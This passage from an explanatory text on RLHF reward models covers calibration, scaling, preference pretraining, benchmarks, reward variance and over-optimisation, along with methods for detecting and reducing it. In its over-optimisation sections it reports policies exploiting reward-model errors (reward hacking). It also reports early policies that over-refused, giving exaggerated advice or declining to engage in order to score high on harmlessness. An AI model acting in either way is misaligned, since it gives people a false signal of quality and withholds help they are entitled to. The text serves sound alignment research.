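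Bai and colleagues checked calibration by plotting their preference models' accuracy against the gap between the scores of the two replies being compared. A model trained only on helpfulness data followed the predicted curve closely. One trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident, meaning people agreed with it a little more often than its scores implied. Good calibration lets developers convert a gain in reward into a win rate. If a policy's replies score 1 point higher than before, people should prefer them about 73% of the time. The researchers trusted this conversion only for replies similar to those in the training data and within the range of scores they had checked.

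Accuracy fell when both replies had high scores. Bai and colleagues give three reasons: the training data contained few very good replies, good replies are harder to tell apart, and two high-scoring replies usually have similar scores. They therefore expected reinforcement learning to bring diminishing improvements once a policy scored highly.

An accuracy figure also applies only to the kind of comparison tested. Anthropic's preference models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness, and vice versa. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, a preference model trained on both got 86% right, while another group had reported an average of 75% for people. Yet it was confidently wrong on a few pairs, where it scored a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, the misleading answer gave the number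 of US presidential electors as 270 (there are 538). The researchers had written that answer, so it was probably unlike the model-generated replies in the training data.

### More comparisons and larger models

Stiennon's team found that doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8. If those rates continued, a gain of 5 points would require about 23 times as many comparisons, or 1.5 million instead of 65,000. A model about seven times as large would achieve the same gain with no extra labelling. Bai and colleagues also found that each doubling of data or model size added a roughly constant amount of accuracy, in models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, though the trend was less regular when they mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data.

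A reward model's accuracy also depends partly on the model it is built from. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained about 120 reward models with 8 billion parameters and five with 70 billion, varying the starting model, the comparisons and the training settings. Larger reward models generally did better, but at judging mathematics, those based on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters beat those based on Llama models with 70 billion. Qwen's models are themselves strong at mathematics.

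The team trained reward models on two sets of comparisons. The set from Skywork AI improved judgements of safety and relevance, while the set from the Allen Institute for AI's Tulu project improved judgements of factual accuracy. Combining them gave the best average score for every starting model. The team also questioned the custom of training for only one pass through the data, since eight of its 18 best models were trained for two.

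The starting model's fine-tuning also mattered. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B come from the same pretrained model, but reward models based on the former scored higher. Ouyang's team, however, had found little difference between starting from plain GPT-3 and from a fine-tuned version. Models learn much more from modern fine-tuning than they did from InstructGPT's supervised stage, which may explain why the choice matters more now.

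### Learning from public votes first

A team with few comparisons of its own can start by training its preference model on judgements that people have already made for other reasons. This stage comes between ordinary language-model pretraining and training on the team's own comparisons. Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic called it preference model pretraining in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They built millions of pairs from answers on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, comments on Reddit, and Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism.

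Researchers got better results from pretraining a reward model on forum votes when they converted each ranking of two answers into a simpler task. If answer A had beaten answer B, the model learned to score A labelled "good" above A labelled "bad", and B labelled "bad" above B labelled "good". The researchers suspected that a model trained directly on the rankings would later have to unlearn some of them. With only 500 pairs for the final training stage, this pretraining clearly improved the accuracy of models with more than about a billion parameters, but did not seem to help smaller ones.

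Askell and colleagues also tested learning from comparisons against imitation, in which a language model is trained to imitate only the good examples and then ranks new outputs by the average log-probability it gives their tokens. Learning from comparisons worked much better for tasks where quality is a matter of degree, such as choosing the better summary, but brought little benefit for tasks with right and wrong answers, such as identifying Python functions that pass their tests.

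The researchers' explanation is that a model trained by imitation must either learn from only the best examples, which are few, or copy mediocre ones too. That problem largely disappears when every correct answer is equally good. The result for code may also reflect an unusually strong imitation model, since the models had already been trained on a lot of Python. A similar experiment on mathematics problems had produced a different result.

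*WorldPM* applied the idea on a much larger scale. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, first trained three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model, each on 800,000 pairs from a different forum. The Stack Exchange version averaged 84.4% on RewardBench, compared with 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. A version trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics board reached 83.3%, which means much of what it learned applied to other subjects.

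The team then collected 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, each made of two answers to one question with different net votes, and trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. With more data, the models got steadily better at detecting well-written answers that were wrong or irrelevant. Only the 72-billion-parameter model improved consistently on tests of judging correctness in code, mathematics and science. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any of those tests.

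More training data didn't improve the scores of models of any size on tests of people's general preferences. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to differences in taste over length and formatting. When they adjusted for style, the largest model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one, but more training data still didn't help.

The next table shows the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy after further training on three ordinary preference datasets, with and without the Stack Exchange stage. The code test has known correct answers, and the votes come from visitors to LMArena. Both sets of figures are adjusted for style.

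| Dataset for final training | Code, without forum stage | Code, with forum stage | Votes, without forum stage | Votes, with forum stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | 60.8% | 69.3% | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 pairs | 67.3% | 70.2% | 65.1% | 66.9% |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 pairs | 72.2% | 73.5% | 68.1% | 68.9% |

The forum stage helped most when the final dataset was small, but it didn't fully replace ordinary comparisons. The model trained on 800,000 comparisons without the forum stage still beat the one trained on 7,000 with it.

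### Pretraining without human judgements

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes human judgements from the extra stage. Its method, POLAR, samples outputs from many language models. The reward model takes a prompt and two outputs, and learns to give a higher score when both outputs come from the same language model. A computer can produce unlimited examples of this kind because the source of each output is recorded when it is sampled.

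This teaches the reward model to measure how similar two outputs are, but not which is better. In a second stage, people rank three outputs for each prompt, and the reward model learns to score the best and second-best as more similar than the best and worst. During reinforcement learning, the reward model compares each of the policy's outputs with a good reference answer, so the developer needs one for every training prompt.

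POLAR reward models come in two sizes, with 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters. On science and technical questions, the larger one predicted people's rankings with 81.0% accuracy, compared with 54.8% for the best existing reward model tested. On creative writing, the figures were 85.5% and 57.9%. The task suited POLAR because it involved choosing between the second- and third-ranked answers with the top-ranked one as a reference. The researchers tried the other reward models with and without the reference and reported the better result, but those models had never trained on inputs that included one.

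Results from reinforcement learning show more clearly what each part contributed. A policy based on InternLM3, an 8-billion-parameter model, averaged 56.5 on 20 benchmarks before reinforcement learning. An ordinary reward model raised the average to 59.7, adding reference answers raised it to 60.8, and POLAR's pretraining raised it to 63.2. Fine-tuning the policy directly on the reference answers brought no improvement, so the gain did not come simply from copying good answers.

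Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI focused on the quality of the comparisons. They trained eight Skywork-Reward-V2 models, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, on the 26 million comparisons that remained after checking. Across seven benchmarks, their 1.7-billion-parameter model did better on average than the best earlier 70-billion-parameter reward model. Their best 8-billion-parameter model ranked first among open reward models on all seven.

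Results from Malik's team suggest that newer starting models explain at most part of that progress. Skywork's earlier and newer reward models were both based on Llama 3.1 8B, but the earlier one scored 73.1% on RewardBench 2 and the newer one scored 84.1%. The new comparisons and changes in training are therefore the likely cause of that difference.

### How benchmarks test reward models

A benchmark tests every reward model on the same held-out comparisons, so developers can compare the models' accuracy. RewardBench, from 2024, contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, such as a working program and one with a bug. The prompts cover chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

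As scores on RewardBench rose, it became less useful for separating the best models. RewardBench 2 is harder partly because each prompt usually has one good response and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. If its errors were independent, a reward model that ranks the good response above any one bad response 90% of the time would pick it from all four only about 73% of the time. Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the 1,865 prompts from previously unreleased conversations between people and chatbots, because reward models may have trained on older test prompts. Models that led on RewardBench scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2.

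The test has six parts. In one, the good response must obey an exact instruction, such as avoiding the letter *u*. Another, called Ties, includes questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, with a larger gap between right and wrong answers than among the right ones. If it scored "red" well above the other right answers, reinforcement learning might teach a policy to always answer "red".

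The table compares three of the strongest models in the team's results. The first is a scalar reward model, and the other two are general-purpose language models from 2025 used as judges.

| Model | Average | Factual accuracy | Exact instructions | Mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 |
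| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 |

The Skywork model had the highest average, but even it failed a third of the prompts with exact instructions. Two language models produced the factual labels, and the team kept only the prompts on which both agreed, so errors that both models made could remain in the test.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced a larger benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, with 18,593 prompts and 113,836 responses. One part measures how well a reward model predicts LMArena visitors' votes. The other uses questions with checkable answers in subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. Its developers checked the benchmark against the results of RLHF training, which the developers of RewardBench had not done. They also found that among the best reward models, higher RewardBench scores were correlated with worse results after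 RLHF.

### Whether a better score produces a better policy

Malik's team tested this for both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In the best-of-n test, a version of Tulu 3 8B that had received only supervised fine-tuning wrote 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests, and 113 reward models each chose the best. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers it chose, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The team used a fairly weak generative model because stronger ones often gave 16 answers of similar quality. The correlation may therefore be lower for the models that developers now deploy.

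The team used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the same supervised model with 17 different reward models. Before PPO, the supervised model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The next table gives five of the results.

| Reward model starts from | Comparisons it trained on | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as the policy | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
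| Same model as the policy | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Same model as the policy | Tulu, with three passes | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Same model as the policy | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The first three reward models differ by 18 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them are almost equally good. Only very poor reward models, with scores of 42 or less, produced clearly worse policies under otherwise similar conditions. The benchmark can therefore identify a bad reward model, but it is little help in predicting which of several decent ones will work best with PPO.

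The last reward model had the highest benchmark score and chose the best answers in best-of-n sampling, yet PPO with it hardly improved the policy. Its starting model and the policy came from the same pretrained Llama model but were fine-tuned differently. The fourth row shows that training the reward model on prompts different from the policy's Tulu prompts also did harm. The team repeated the runs for the mismatched reward models with a weaker KL penalty, and the difference remained. Scores on RewardBench, Preference Proxy Evaluations and another benchmark also failed to predict this difference.

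These experiments used a single policy, and results from other teams show that a mismatch doesn't always prevent improvement. POLAR started from an InternLM model, but Dou and colleagues used it to raise a Llama model's average score from 47.4 to 56.3 and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's from 64.5 to 70.5. POLAR may depend less on the policy's usual style of output because it has a reference answer. Ordinary reward models from other families also helped those policies in some cases, though usually by only 1 to 3 points.

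Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training method of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own starting model and prompts, instead of downloading the finished model. This takes more computation, but much less than a failed run of reinforcement learning. Training one of their 8-billion-parameter reward models took 64 GPU-hours per pass through the data, while each PPO experiment ran for two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours.

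POLAR's results also show that reward models with similar accuracy can differ in how well they train a policy. Its two versions predicted human preferences about equally well, but the Llama policy averaged 56.3 when trained with the larger one and 52.7 with the smaller one. Reward models without POLAR's pretraining were also competitive on accuracy but worked less well in reinforcement learning.

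### Accurate scores that barely vary

One possible reason is that accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Suppose a reward model gives three summaries that the policy often writes scores of 1.01, 1.00 and 0.99, and gives gibberish a score of −5. It may rank all four correctly. But the policy almost never writes gibberish, so the expected reward is about 1.00 and the best summary has an advantage of only 0.01. Training therefore does little to make that summary more likely.

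Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call the relevant quantity reward variance. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two outputs that the policy writes for the same prompt:

reward variance = ½ × average of (*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′))²

There is a proven lower limit on the time that training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount. The limit is proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the limit 10 times longer. It applies to gains in true quality as well as in the reward model's score, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly.

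The proof assumes very small, exact updates, whereas real training estimates each update from a sample of outputs. It also assumes the ordinary RLHF objective. GRPO rescales the scores in each group, which would enlarge the tiny gaps in the example and any errors in them.

The researchers then tested the idea on Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the standard of true quality. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's judgements, varying the share of the training comparisons that were between the policy's own outputs. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. All the scores were on a common scale, so larger numbers alone could not explain differences in variance.

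| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on other models' outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained half on the policy's outputs | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained only on other models' outputs | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| ArmoRM | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with compressed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed version of ArmoRM improved true quality much more slowly than the less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on one of the five imperfect reward models worked better than training on ArmoRM itself. After the first pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true quality, while accuracy on the policy's outputs had a correlation of −0.28. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These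 correlations come from only six reward models, and the researchers designed one of them to be accurate but produce slow improvement, so they don't show that accuracy usually makes training worse.

Accuracy mattered more as training continued. With the imperfect reward models, true quality levelled off sooner and could eventually fall. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also generally reached a given true quality while moving less from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, because only the order of the scores matters. This fits Malik's finding that benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-n results much better than PPO results.

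The experiment also shows why a benchmark can mislead a developer about how accurate a reward model will be on a particular policy's outputs. Benchmarks mostly use outputs from other models. The reward model trained without any of the policy's outputs was among the most accurate of the five on outputs from other models, but on the policy's outputs it was the least accurate and its scores varied least.

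Reward variance also depends on which outputs the policy tends to produce, so the same reward model can suit one policy and not another. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The best reward model for improving true quality differed between policies. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own reward the most, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gain in true quality.

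## What happens when the score is pushed too far

Training a policy to raise a reward model's score improves the policy's outputs up to a point. Past that point, the score keeps rising while the outputs get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target.

Stiennon and colleagues saw this with their Reddit summaries. They used PPO to train several policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some moved much further from the supervised model than others. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the posters. Policies that moved a short way improved, but as they moved further, labellers liked the summaries less and less, until the reward model's predictions were anti-correlated with the labellers'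 choices. Published samples from a policy that had moved 250 nats from the supervised model were long, poor and full of oddities, although they still gave the rough gist of the post.

Even the project's main policy produced summaries that were harder to score. The larger reward model agreed with labellers on 69.7% of pairs written by the supervised model, but only 62.3% of pairs written by the policy of the same size. But labellers' agreement with each other also fell, from 71% to 60% (±6 points), so the policy's summaries may have been harder to tell apart.

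### Measuring the rise and fall

Mapping this curve precisely would take a very large number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score, the gold reward, as true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the output with the higher gold reward as better. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. The score from a smaller model was called the proxy reward. The team optimised against a proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and measured how the gold reward changed.

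They expressed the distance from the starting policy as *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes, doubling the change in every probability roughly quadruples the KL divergence, so *d* doubles. If the starting policy's average gold reward is 0, these formulas fit the results:

best-of-n: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here *R* is the gold reward, α controls the early improvement and β controls how quickly it runs out. Both α and β depend on the proxy and on the method, so an α for best-of-n can't be compared with one for reinforcement learning.

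Gao's team found the formulas by trial and error. They chose the one for best-of-n using data up to *n* = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then tested it successfully on up to 60,000 samples. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite, but the alternatives fitted worse.

The gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2β*d*, so the peak is at *d* = α/2β and its height is α²/4β. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log *d*, so the peak is at *d* = *e*^(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that value of *d*. The next table shows best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.2.

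| Distance *d* | KL divergence | Samples per prompt | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 nat | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 nats | 150 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 (peak) | 6.25 nats | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 9 nats | 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 16 nats | 24 million | 0.80 |

The curve is almost flat near its peak. In this example, a developer who stops at 150 samples gets 96% of the possible improvement with about a tenth of the computation needed to reach the peak. Best-of-n also avoids the worst over-optimisation, because it would need about 10¹⁰⁹ samples to reach a distance of 250 nats from the original model. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the last one and the distance keeps growing.

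The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts behave much less regularly. One prompt in Gao's experiments was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the proxy selected "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. With 100, it selected a muddled description of a tornado, which raised the proxy reward from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold reward to −0.34. With 30,000, it selected an answer about potholes, which had a gold reward of 0.55. That is higher than the reward for the sponge, which suggests that the gold model also makes mistakes.

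### What changes the curve

Larger proxy reward models were less prone to over-optimisation. With the policy and the number of comparisons held fixed, β fell smoothly with proxy size, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every proxy size.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times gave no higher a gold reward than training on them once, while training once on 8,000 gave a substantially higher one. Gao and colleagues suspected that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, whether that loss was achieved with a larger model or more data, but found only weak evidence for this.

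The size of the policy made little difference to over-optimisation, although a more capable policy might be expected to exploit the proxy's errors sooner. The gold reward peaked at almost the same distance for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was nearly identical. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher level. These results don't establish a trend, because they cover only two sizes.

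As described earlier, adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early.

### Noise in the scores

A high score can reflect high quality, an error that inflates the score, or both. Suppose the score is the sum of true quality and the reward model's error, which are independent and normally distributed, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An output can score 4 with a quality of 2 and an error of 2, or with a quality of 4 and no error. The first combination is about 55 times as likely, because two moderately unusual values are more common than one extreme value. On average, outputs that score 4 have a quality of 2.

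Gao and colleagues give the general rule for this case:

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Var stands for variance, the square of the standard deviation. The fraction is always positive, so a higher score means higher expected quality. This kind of noise makes the proxy reward overstate the improvement, but it can't make true quality fall, so the fall that Gao's team observed must have another cause.

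In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Suppose the error exceeds a large number *t* with probability 1/*t*³. A policy could behave exactly like the starting policy 99% of the time and use the other 1% for outputs with errors above 1,000. Its average score would rise by more than 10, while its KL divergence from the starting policy would be only 0.15 nats. If it instead used 0.1% of its outputs for errors above 10,000, the average would still rise by more than 10, but the divergence would be 0.02 nats.

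Continuing in this way, the policy can gain unlimited reward while its KL divergence shrinks towards zero. Nearly all its outputs are the same as before, so they are no better, and a KL penalty does not prevent this. With normally distributed errors, the first version of the trick would require a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the KL penalty makes the best policy's true quality rise without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit and errors are light-tailed and independent of quality.

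Researchers looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model roughly followed a normal distribution. The researchers then used a search algorithm to find token sequences that scored unusually high under the larger reward model. Producing the best one 1% of the time would mean a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model and would raise the average score by less than 0.03. Both results suggest that the tails are light, but the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores don't strictly prove that the errors are light-tailed.

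### Errors that depend on quality

Gao's results are puzzling if the tails are light. Kwa and colleagues think they arise because errors depend on quality. Heavy tails alone could not push quality below its starting level. If errors are independent of quality, a better output is always at least as likely as a worse one to exceed a given score, so keeping only high-scoring outputs can't reduce average quality.

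This guarantee no longer holds if the reward model's errors depend on quality, even if the model has no overall bias. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores every above-average output perfectly, but adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of below-average ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality.

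| Outputs kept | Average quality |
|---|---|
| All | 0 |
| Score above 0 | 0.43 |
| Score above 1 | 0.72 |
| Score above 2 | 0.44 |
| Score above 3 | −0.22 |
| Score above 4 | −0.43 |

Mild selection works because it removes many bad outputs. But excellent outputs are rarer than bad ones whose scores are far too high by chance, so strict selection keeps mostly bad ones. As selection gets stricter, quality rises, then falls, and ends up below where it started, as in the experiments.

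Real reward models may behave similarly, because their training data provide little information about outputs that differ from the ones people judged. This problem, called distribution shift, arises as the policy's outputs change. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained only on cases where the longer answer is better, which will keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping. They expected this kind of failure to account for most of the β term, and noise to account for part of the shortfall in α, but they did not test this directly.

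### How much improvement the comparisons can support

Gao's team varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a developer has *M* comparisons and lets the policy move up to *K* nats, the attainable improvement grows roughly in proportion to:

√min(log *M*, *K*)

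The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. With 3,000 comparisons, log *M* is about 8, so moving the policy much further than 8 nats brings no more improvement. A developer can raise this limit by collecting more comparisons, but it grows only with the logarithm of their number.

The proof uses a simplified model in which each possible response has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, and only a fraction *p* of the responses are relevant to any given prompt. The limit comes from two separate arguments.

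1. *The KL budget.* The starting policy knows nothing about quality, so its responses are average. A standard inequality from information theory shows that a policy within *K* nats of it can improve average quality by at most *K*/*t* + *t*σ²/2, for any positive number *t*. The tightest limit comes from *t* = √(2*K*)/σ, which gives σ√(2*K*).

2. *The data.* *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different responses, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons reveal nothing about any other response, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of these. The best of *N* normally distributed values is, on average, at most σ√(2 log *N*) above the mean. A careful version of the argument gives a limit of σ√(2 log(1 + 2*pM*)).

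Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to these limits. They pick about √(2*M*) responses and compare every pair, which reveals their full ranking. For large *K* and *M*, choosing the best relevant response within the KL budget gives an improvement within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit. The same rate holds when the labels have the kind of noise the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

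The formula implies that extra comparisons bring steeply diminishing returns. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises log *M* from 8.0 to 12.6. If data are the limiting factor and the other constants stay fixed, the attainable improvement grows by a factor of √(12.6/8.0), an increase of about a quarter. At the $1 per comparison assumed in the earlier budget, the extra comparisons would cost $297,000. The estimated increase is sensitive to *p*, however. If only 1% of responses were relevant to each prompt, the full formula would give about 45%.

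To test the formula, the team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA as the gold standard. They generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 LMArena prompts, paired them, and trained Qwen reward models on 600 to 300,000 of the resulting comparisons. Each reward model then selected from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and the team recorded the highest average gold reward its selections reached at any number of samples.

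The table shows how well four formulas fitted these peaks when the labels contained no noise and the reward model had 0.6 billion parameters. An R² of 1 means a perfect fit.

| Improvement grows with | R² |
|---|---|
| √log *M* | 0.992 |
| log *M* | 0.990 |
| √*M* | 0.803 |
| *M* | 0.571 |

The results clearly favour logarithmic growth over anything faster, but the evidence for the square-root formula is weaker. That formula fitted significantly better than log *M* for noise-free reward models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, but not for the smallest. When the team added noise that reversed a third of the labels, R² for the square-root formula fell to between 0.947 and 0.963, and log *M* fitted the smallest model slightly better. Each fit uses only ten reward models and includes an adjustable starting level, so the predicted increase of a quarter comes from the theory, not the fitted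 curves.

The experiment also differs from the theory in an important way. In the proof, a comparison provides no information about any response outside the pair. Real reward models generalise to outputs that nobody has judged, including every response in the test. The gold rewards weren't normally distributed either. The formula may still describe the real pattern, but the proof doesn't fully explain why it should.

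The researchers added comparisons by adding prompts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied ones. They also trained no policies. They used best-of-n and reweighted the sampled responses to calculate what an ideal policy under a KL penalty would do. Since PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, a developer shouldn't treat log *M* as a stopping point for PPO.

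Both this study and Gao's used a reward model, the gold model, in place of people, and the proxy and gold models may share mistakes that people would notice. Gao and colleagues also point out that labels can differ from what people want, for example when labellers choose an answer that only appears to meet the request. An experiment that treats the labels as the truth leaves out this source of over-optimisation.

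### Detecting over-optimisation

Developers can look for over-optimisation without collecting new judgements. For their 2022 assistant, Anthropic's researchers split their comparisons into two halves and trained a preference model on each. They trained policies against the first model and used the second to score the same outputs. Both scores should rise if a policy is improving, but only the first should keep rising if the policy is exploiting errors peculiar to the first model.

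The two models' scores agreed closely early in training and then diverged, with the second model giving the lower score. Larger preference models were more robust. Policies trained against small preference models eventually received poor scores from a 52-billion-parameter one.

This check can miss errors that both models share, and shared errors are likely when the same crowdworkers supplied both halves of the data. It also leaves each model with half as many comparisons. In Stiennon's summarisation project, halving the data lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, so the loss may be small.

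Anthropic's researchers also noticed over-optimisation by reading the outputs. Some early policies responded to any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated advice, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed slight displeasure. A policy can get a high harmlessness score by declining to engage, which is easier to learn than being helpful. A later policy's harmlessness scores reached the top of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still well inside it. A policy can therefore be over-optimised for harmlessness while it is still under-optimised for helpfulness.

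### Reducing it

Fresh comparisons help to counter distribution shift, and Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate by how much. Suppose a team covers a total distance *d* in *k* equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each one. Every round contributes (*d*/*k*)(α − β log(*d*/*k*)), so the total is:

*R* = *d*(α − β log *d* + β log *k*)

With α = 1, β = 0.4 and *d* = 6, a single round gives a gold reward of 1.70 and two rounds give 3.36. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together, but the team tested neither assumption. It also can't hold for very large *k*, since it predicts unlimited improvement from ever smaller rounds. Anthropic's weekly updates helped, but the test didn't isolate the effect of fresh comparisons.

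Another approach is to average the scores of an ensemble of reward models, as Christiano's team did, which reduces independent errors. If error and quality have equal variance, true quality rises half as fast as one reward model's score. It rises 80% as fast as the average score of four reward models with independent errors. But if half of the error variance is common to all four, the figure is only 62%, and even an unlimited number of reward models couldn't raise it above 67%. Developers can also average the weights of several reward models to make a single network, which takes less compute to run than an ensemble.

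A pessimistic score, such as the lowest from several reward models, penalises outputs the models disagree about. Suppose three reward models give an ordinary summary scores of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and give a strange one 0.4, 0.5 and 3.0. The strange summary has the higher average, 1.3 against 1.0, but the ordinary summary ranks higher on the lowest score, 0.9 against 0.4. The method fails when all the reward models overrate the strange summary.

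Published results suggest that these methods help but don't solve the problem. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or pessimistic scores reduced over-optimisation. The title of one, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Aouad and colleagues also cite a proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) that, for a simple class of reward models, a policy trained on the ordinary scores can fail where one trained on pessimistic scores succeeds. The proof requires the comparisons to cover the relevant outputs well enough. The same rise and fall also occurs in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

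Changing the penalty may not help much if errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues discuss a proposal to penalise changes in the situations a policy reaches instead of changes in its individual choices, and argue that KL divergence has the same weakness when used this way. They also prove a similar result without a KL penalty. If a system accepts every output that scores above a threshold and the errors are heavy-tailed enough, average quality returns to its starting level as the threshold rises.

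Capping the reward prevents this particular failure, because no single output can then have an enormous score. StepFun's win rates are capped in this way, since they lie between 0 and 1. A cap can distort the goal when extreme outcomes matter, as in a trading system, where very large losses should count heavily. It also doesn't correct moderate errors. The tornado answer had a proxy reward of 0.90, and the pothole answer, which the gold model scored highest, had 0.95, so any cap that left the pothole answer's reward unchanged would also have left the tornado answer's unchanged.

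## What the score gets wrong about human preferences

Over-optimisation magnifies errors that a reward model already has. Some come from the raters, who may prefer the worse output because its mistakes are hard to spot. Others come from the reward model, which may learn a shortcut, such as favouring longer answers, that predicts most of the raters' choices but isn't the reason for them. And when people disagree, no single score can match everyone's preferences.

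These problems need different remedies. Developers can detect a shortcut in the reward model by comparing its choices with people's, and can often correct it by collecting more varied comparisons. More labels from the same people won't correct a mistake that most of them share. If people want different things, someone still has to decide whose preferences the score should follow, even when the raters are careful and the model fits their judgements perfectly.

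### Longer answers

A comparison records which output won but not why. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two answers about mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy. One answer is short and correct, and the other is long and wrong. A reward model scored the correct answer 1.23 and the wrong one −0.92. That order is right, but the wrong answer could have scored lower because of its error, its length, or both. In many datasets the better answer tends to be the longer one, so a reward model can predict many choices from length alone.

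Stiennon and colleagues found this shortcut in their summarisation project. They asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits, then tested whether reward models and other people preferred the edited versions. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred them 82.8% of the time, and people 84.1%. But when the edit made the summary shorter, the model's rate fell to 62.6% and people's only to 76.4%. If more than about a tenth of the edits shortened the summary, the model must have preferred the other edits more often than people did.

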